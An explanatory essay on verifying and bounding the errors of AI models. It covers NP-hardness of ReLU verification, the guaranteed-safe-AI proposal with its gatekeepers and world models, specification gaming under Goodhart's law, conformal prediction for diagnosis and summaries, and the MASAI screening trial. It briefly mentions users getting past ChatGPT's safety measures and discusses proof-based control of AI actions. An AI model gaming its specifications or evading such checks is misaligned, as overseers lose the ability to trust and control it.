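Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for the variables makes every clause true.

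This clause is false only when x₂ is 1 and the other two are 0. The unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of such units, it equals 1 exactly when all the clauses are true. The network's inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a second output rules out fractions. It sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that looks for an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is therefore solving the formula.

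The competition includes 100 such formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't prevent a verifier from deciding many practical problems.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason seems to be harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for neural networks, deciding whether there is one with at most k features is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is strictly larger than NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but checking a proposed set of features here means showing that every input that agrees with the original on those features gets the same prediction. Even for decision trees, finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, although a minimal one is easy to compute.

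These results still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that disproved it in October 2026. NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis, and whether NP-complete problems have truly fast solutions is still unknown. However, claims about running time that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. For example, the encoding above uses one unit for each clause and two for each variable, so the hypothesis implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of units, a conclusion that no longer follows.

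Verifiers have not become faster as a result. A running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still be far too long. Translating a real network's arithmetic into 3-SAT may also require many more variables than the network has units.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to provide proofs about what an AI system does to the world, and not only about its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components, and rank the ways of building each one by how much safety it would provide:

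| Component | Purpose | A low level | The highest level or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's outputs | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A complete account of what people want in every context |
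| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model | Informal testing | A proof short enough for people to read |

They argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, noting that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release and users still found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% as engineers came to understand the theory.

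The drone task in the competition is a small version of the proposal. The specification requires the drone to return to a stable position. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases as the drone moves, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy until it settles at the bottom. The verifier checks all starting points in a region at once, and if the function decreases from every one of them, the drone must settle. But the world model is a small network trained to imitate the physics of a simplified, two-dimensional drone, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

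Critics doubt that anyone could build a world model adequate for more ambitious uses. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about a system of symbols, not the physical world. He added that nobody can measure the world's starting conditions, such as the state of a person's body, in enough detail for many of the proposed guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

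The third reply is the strongest, because people can examine an explicit assumption. The first is correct, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001, it holds with a probability of at least 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. The second shows at most that an accurate world model could exist inside an AI system, and if people cannot read that model, the inscrutability has only moved from one model to another.

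The proposal is far from usable in medicine. One of the paper's examples is a diagnostic system whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. Neither the specification nor the model exists in a form that a verifier could use. Dalrymple and colleagues present some of their examples as long-term ambitions, and also propose simpler targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

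The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks its actions against a proof. The programme has since changed course and cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for it. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

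Ammann, the programme's director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme, which is due to end in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. This would be valuable, but a firewall is ordinary software with a fairly clear purpose, so success there would not show that anyone can write a specification for medical advice.

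### What a specification leaves out

AI models can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with such a proof. If the checking program is correct, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one people care about. Mathematicians can usually do this because their statements are short and use terms with agreed definitions. Ammann notes that as the search for proofs scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those carefully.

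Language models can also help write specifications. *ConVer* (2026) uses them to write contracts, which state what each part of a program may assume and what it must guarantee. A conventional verifier then checks the program. The verifier alone succeeded on 42% of 24 difficult programs, and adding the best of three models raised this to 62%. *ConVer* concludes that contract quality is now the limiting factor. These contracts only have to help prove a property that someone has already chosen, which is easier than deciding which properties a program should have.

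A specification can fail by covering only one kind of error. If it requires only that a model never miss an illness, a model that flags every patient meets it. The adviser in the NOHARM study that recommended nothing would meet any specification that only listed forbidden advice. A useful specification has to limit both kinds of error, and limiting omissions, like measuring recall, requires a list of what the output should contain.

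A proof can also cover the wrong cases. Suppose a hospital asks for proof that its diagnostic model flags every patient who has had a certain blood test. A model that relies only on whether a patient has had the test would pass, but it would miss ill patients whose doctors had not ordered it. The proof would not reveal this gap because it does not cover those patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using learned components to specify concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as using a network to classify what counts as harm. But if a second network were used to define a plasma cell, a proof could show only that the first network's classifications matched the second's, and both might miss the same unusual cells. A simple measure that normally tracks harm may also stop doing so once a system searches for ways to satisfy it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues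 conclude that a specification for a powerful system may have to be very accurate to remain reliable. They suggest that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can decide which is right.

When a concept is hard to define, people can sometimes specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision and try to prove that a car always keeps enough distance to stop. A hospital could ask for proof that an infusion pump never exceeds a maximum dose, whatever a model recommends. This would prevent one dangerous error of commission, but it wouldn't help a patient for whom the model recommended too little.

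Even a good specification protects people only if the proof applies to the system they use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the main things to check when formal verification is used as evidence of safety. Developers who retrain a network have to run the verifier again, because the earlier proof covered only the old parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite successful attacks on formally verified systems that exploited physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had not covered.

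## What can be guaranteed without understanding the model?

People can put an upper limit on how often a model errs by checking its outputs against known answers, even if nobody understands how it works. They can also adjust the outputs so that the model leaves out the right answer, or includes a false claim, at no more than a chosen rate. These guarantees hold only on average, and only if new cases resemble the ones used for checking, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a range.

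### How much a clean test shows

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent test cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if the model makes no errors, or about 4,700 if it makes one.

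To show that a model misses fewer than about 0.1% of illnesses, a test needs about 3,000 ill patients. If 1% of patients are ill, researchers have to examine about 300,000 people to find that many. The later study of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, included 434 women with malignant tumours. Even if the model had found every one, the study would have shown only that it misses fewer than about 0.7% of malignant tumours.

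The bound also fails if the cases are not independent. Three thousand images of 30 patients provide much less evidence than 3,000 images of different patients, because a model that fails on one image of a patient will often fail on the others. Picking the best of many models can also make the chosen model look better than it is. If 20 models each have an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and developers test each on a separate set of 3,000 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make no errors.

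### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. A hospital that accepts a 10% error rate could use it like this:

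1. The hospital collects 99 calibration cases, which are cases that the model did not see in training and for which doctors know the right diagnosis.
2. It gives each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule is to take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the accepted error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
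4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.83, the list contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure, 0.15 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.05 for asthma, the hospital would list pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the list includes the true diagnosis. (This assumes that no two scores are equal.)

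This argument holds even if the model is poor. If a model gave random scores to ten possible diagnoses, the method would still include the right one 90% of the time, but it would list about nine of the ten. The method limits how often the right diagnosis is left out, but a poor model leads to longer lists with more wrong diagnoses. A long list at least shows the doctor that the model's prediction is uncertain.

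The number of calibration cases limits how low an error rate the hospital can guarantee. With 99 cases, it can guarantee at best a 1% error rate, by using the largest score as the cut-off. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, it needs at least 999 cases, and with fewer it has to list every diagnosis.

### Limiting the share that a model misses

Some outputs are partly right, such as an outline that covers most of a tumour. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to limit the average size of such errors. One of their examples is a network that outlines polyps, which are growths in the gut. The network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the outline includes every pixel above a threshold. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp that the outline misses. The researchers choose the highest threshold for which

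(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the new image's loss in the worst case, where the outline misses its polyp completely. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those images can be at most 9.91%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images from five public collections, using 1,000 for calibration and the other 781 for testing. Across 1,000 random splits of the images, the network missed 9.87% of each polyp on average, just under the limit.

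An average of 10% could mean that every outline misses a little of the edge, or that one polyp in ten is left out completely, which would be much worse for patients. A hospital that cares about overlooked polyps could set the loss to 1 if the outline misses more than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise, and apply the same rule.

A lower threshold also marks more healthy tissue. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduces these false positives by taking the limit on omissions into account while training the network, instead of only adjusting the finished one. On polyp images, it kept omissions at the chosen limit and cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

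The original method works only if the loss never rises as the outline grows. The share of a polyp that the outline misses meets this condition, but the share of the outline that is healthy tissue can rise or fall as pixels are added. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for losses like the second, and applies them to outlines of tumours.

### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

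A language model can word an answer in endless ways, so nobody can list all the acceptable ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solve this by making answers less specific. A model that is unsure in which town Abraham Lincoln was born can still correctly say that he was born in Kentucky. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and then splits its answer into separate claims.
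2. It answers the same question five more times. A claim gets a higher score if more of these answers support it.
3. For a set of calibration questions, people check every claim. The researchers find the lowest cut-off for each question that would remove all its false claims.
4. They sort these cut-offs and pick one by the conformal rule. With 49 questions and an accepted error rate of 20%, they would pick the 40th smallest.
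5. For a new question, they delete every claim that scores below the cut-off, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

If the last step neither adds nor removes claims, at least 80% of the new answers will contain no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims themselves:

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
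|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% to 30% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions people typed into Google | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It gave the middle term as i instead of −i, so its total was wrong. The method removed the mistake and left a partial solution, with the middle term still to be worked out.

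The method reduces errors of commission by deleting claims, but some of the deleted claims are true, so it also creates errors of omission. It can even delete every claim. When asked about a Colombian high jumper, GPT-4 gave a detailed biography, but the final answer contained only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine. Such an answer meets the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

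Deleting a claim can also make the remaining ones misleading. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for most adults but can harm an unborn child. If the method deletes the second claim, the answer contains nothing false but could endanger a pregnant reader. In mathematics, a step may make no sense without the steps before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct.

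### Keeping the important sentences

In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in reverse to limit omissions. They shorten a document by deleting sentences and guarantee that enough of the important ones remain.

A language model scores every sentence for importance. For each calibration document, in which the important sentences are already marked, the researchers find the highest cut-off score that still keeps a chosen share of them, such as 80%. With 99 documents and an accepted error rate of 10%, they use the 10th smallest of these cut-offs. There is a 90% chance that a new document's own highest cut-off would be above this one, in which case its summary keeps at least 80% of the important sentences.

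In tests on several kinds of document, Kuwahara and colleagues aimed to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the results included:

| Documents | Share of sentences marked important | Share of sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
| Customer service conversations | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 10% | 26% |
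| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 14% |

The method met its coverage target, but the summaries were long. In the earnings calls, nine sentences in ten were unimportant, yet the method could safely remove fewer than four in ten, because the model's scores did not separate important sentences from unimportant ones well. A better scorer would allow shorter summaries with the same guarantee.

The summaries consist of sentences from the original, so the method adds no invented facts, but they can read awkwardly. Kuwahara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite them more smoothly. The rewritten summaries lost some important content, and the guarantee no longer applied to them. They still did much better than summaries of about the same length that GPT-4o mini wrote directly from the earnings calls. Only 55% to 70% of those direct summaries kept as much important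 content as the researchers had asked for.

### Abstention

A model can also abstain when its confidence is below a cut-off, and pass the case to a person. This prevents an error of commission but leaves an omission if nobody takes up the case. A useful report therefore gives both the error rate among the answers and the share of cases answered. Suppose developers fix the cut-off in advance, and a diagnostic model then answers 600 of 1,000 test cases, all correctly. With 95% confidence, its error rate on such cases is below about 0.5% (3/600), but doctors still have to diagnose the other 400 patients.

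A stricter cut-off can raise the error rate. Suppose a model gives 500 answers and 10 are wrong, a rate of 2%. If the stricter cut-off removes 100 right answers and no wrong ones, the rate rises to 2.5% (10/400). Conformal risk control in its original form cannot guarantee a limit on a rate that may either rise or fall as the cut-off gets stricter, so abstention is another use for the method in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*.

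A hospital that trusts the model whenever conformal prediction lists only one diagnosis may be wrong more than 10% of the time, even if the lists contain the right diagnosis for 90% of all patients. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis and the other 40 get a list of every possible diagnosis. The full lists always contain the right diagnosis, so all ten misses occur among the 60 patients with a single diagnosis, and only 50 of those 60 diagnoses (83%) are right.

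### Where the guarantees fail

Exchangeability fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients are hard to diagnose, and that conformal prediction includes the right diagnosis for 45% of them and for 95% of the others. Coverage is 90% overall, as guaranteed. At a second hospital, where half the patients are hard to diagnose, the same cut-off gives only 70% coverage.

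The guarantee did little for the hard cases even at the first hospital. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple version of the method tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They recommend a version that adds diagnoses, most probable first, until their total probability passes a calibrated level. A hospital can also calibrate each group of patients separately if it has enough cases and has recorded what distinguishes the groups that matter, such as whether a patient with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube.

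The guaranteed 90% is an average over patients, and the actual figure may be very different for any one of them. Mohri and Hashimoto give the same warning about language models, whose answers may be much less accurate for one group of users or one subject than for the rest.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so for a particular set it could easily be 86%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 questions, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

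The labels may also be incomplete, because missed cases leave no record. If a hospital's records show only 60 of 100 ill patients, a model calibrated to find 90% of recorded cases may find only 54 of the 100.

For summaries, the labels also determine what counts as important. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may want different details from the same notes, and each could calibrate the method separately. In their experiment on doctor–patient conversations, GPT-4o mini labeled the important sentences, so the guarantee covers only what it marked as important. If it had not marked a penicillin allergy, a summary could omit the allergy without violating the guarantee.

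### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that good evidence of reliability justifies using a model that nobody can explain. Alex John London, who opposes a general preference for simpler models, points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

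London would allow a model only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and would compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. He would not allow the pneumonia model, which gave asthma patients a low risk of death, to be used for deciding who needs intensive care, because nobody had tested it for that task.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that the process is reliable can include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether the results depend on questionable modelling choices, the model's past record, and expert judgement. They doubt that explanations could replace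 such evidence, because a second model that explains the first also needs evidence that it is right, but they accept that explanations can add to the case for a model's reliability.

They also hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. In one of their examples, a reliable model warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe, so more evidence that the model is reliable would not settle their disagreement.

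Test bounds and conformal methods can replace the vague claim that a model is reliable "most of the time" with a number. It is harder to show that the number applies to the next patient. London's restriction to tested tasks helps if the tests include patients like those who will be affected. In the pneumonia case, the tests would have had to include asthma patients who did not receive intensive care, and withholding that care for a test would have been unethical.

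### Errors no person would make

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) also compares learned models with drugs, but the comparison worries him more. He says we incur "intellectual debt" when we rely on an answer before we can explain it. The debt can be worth taking on, and he thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But without a theory of how a system works, it is hard to predict what it will do in unusual situations. For example, MIT students altered a photo of a cat in a way people couldn't notice, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with full confidence.

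Zittrain adds that systems which work well separately can fail together. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used automatic pricing rules, one setting its price at 99.83% of the other's and the other setting its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they raised both prices by about 27% per round, until a used biology textbook cost more than $1.7 million. Testing either system alone would not have revealed the problem. These were simple handwritten rules, and interactions between learned models would be harder to foresee.

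In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that an error rate is not enough to justify belief in a model's output. They call an error strange if it would strike people as wildly wrong and results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. After such a mistake, we would doubt that he knows what a cube is, despite his record.

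They apply this to an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. If the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, we should side with the system, going by the figures alone. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that we also need to know what kinds of errors it makes. We can usually skip this question with human experts because we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what to expect. Strange errors can also occur without anyone tampering with the input, and nobody can yet predict them.

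This is a good objection to counting errors equally, but people can also measure how much harm errors do. The oncologist makes five times as many errors as the system, so the system is still safer unless its average error is more than five times as harmful as the oncologist's. Conformal risk control can limit average harm just as it limits missed pixels, if researchers can put a figure on the worst possible harm. However, 3,000 test cases without a disastrous error cannot rule out a rate of one in 2,000, which may be too high when an error could kill someone.

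Strange errors are also easier to notice if a person checks the output. A doctor looking at a scan would not believe that it shows a hippopotamus. But a missed tumour looks like any other clear result, even if a doctor would have spotted it easily, so strange omissions are a stronger reason for having a person examine the scan too. Rathkopf and Heinrichs considered a rule that would ban models whose errors are too strange, but noted that no finite test could show that a model meets it, and that it might exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones.

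### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested an AI system in the way London recommends. It compared AI-supported mammography screening with double reading by radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

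The trial recorded most of the cancers that everyone had missed by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The results were:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

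The increase in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not rise. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion. Although the trial included 106,000 women, the comparison is based on only about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it.

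Most of the gain in recall comes from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. But recall improved for invasive cancers and not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so the gain is less likely to be mainly harmless cases. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI support (38 compared with 48), although the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

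The interim results show why the trial's size mattered. According to Sánchez, after the first 80,033 women, readings with AI support had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard readings, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

The trial is strong evidence for using this system in Swedish screening. But at least one radiologist read every image, so the results do not show what would happen if the system cleared women by itself.
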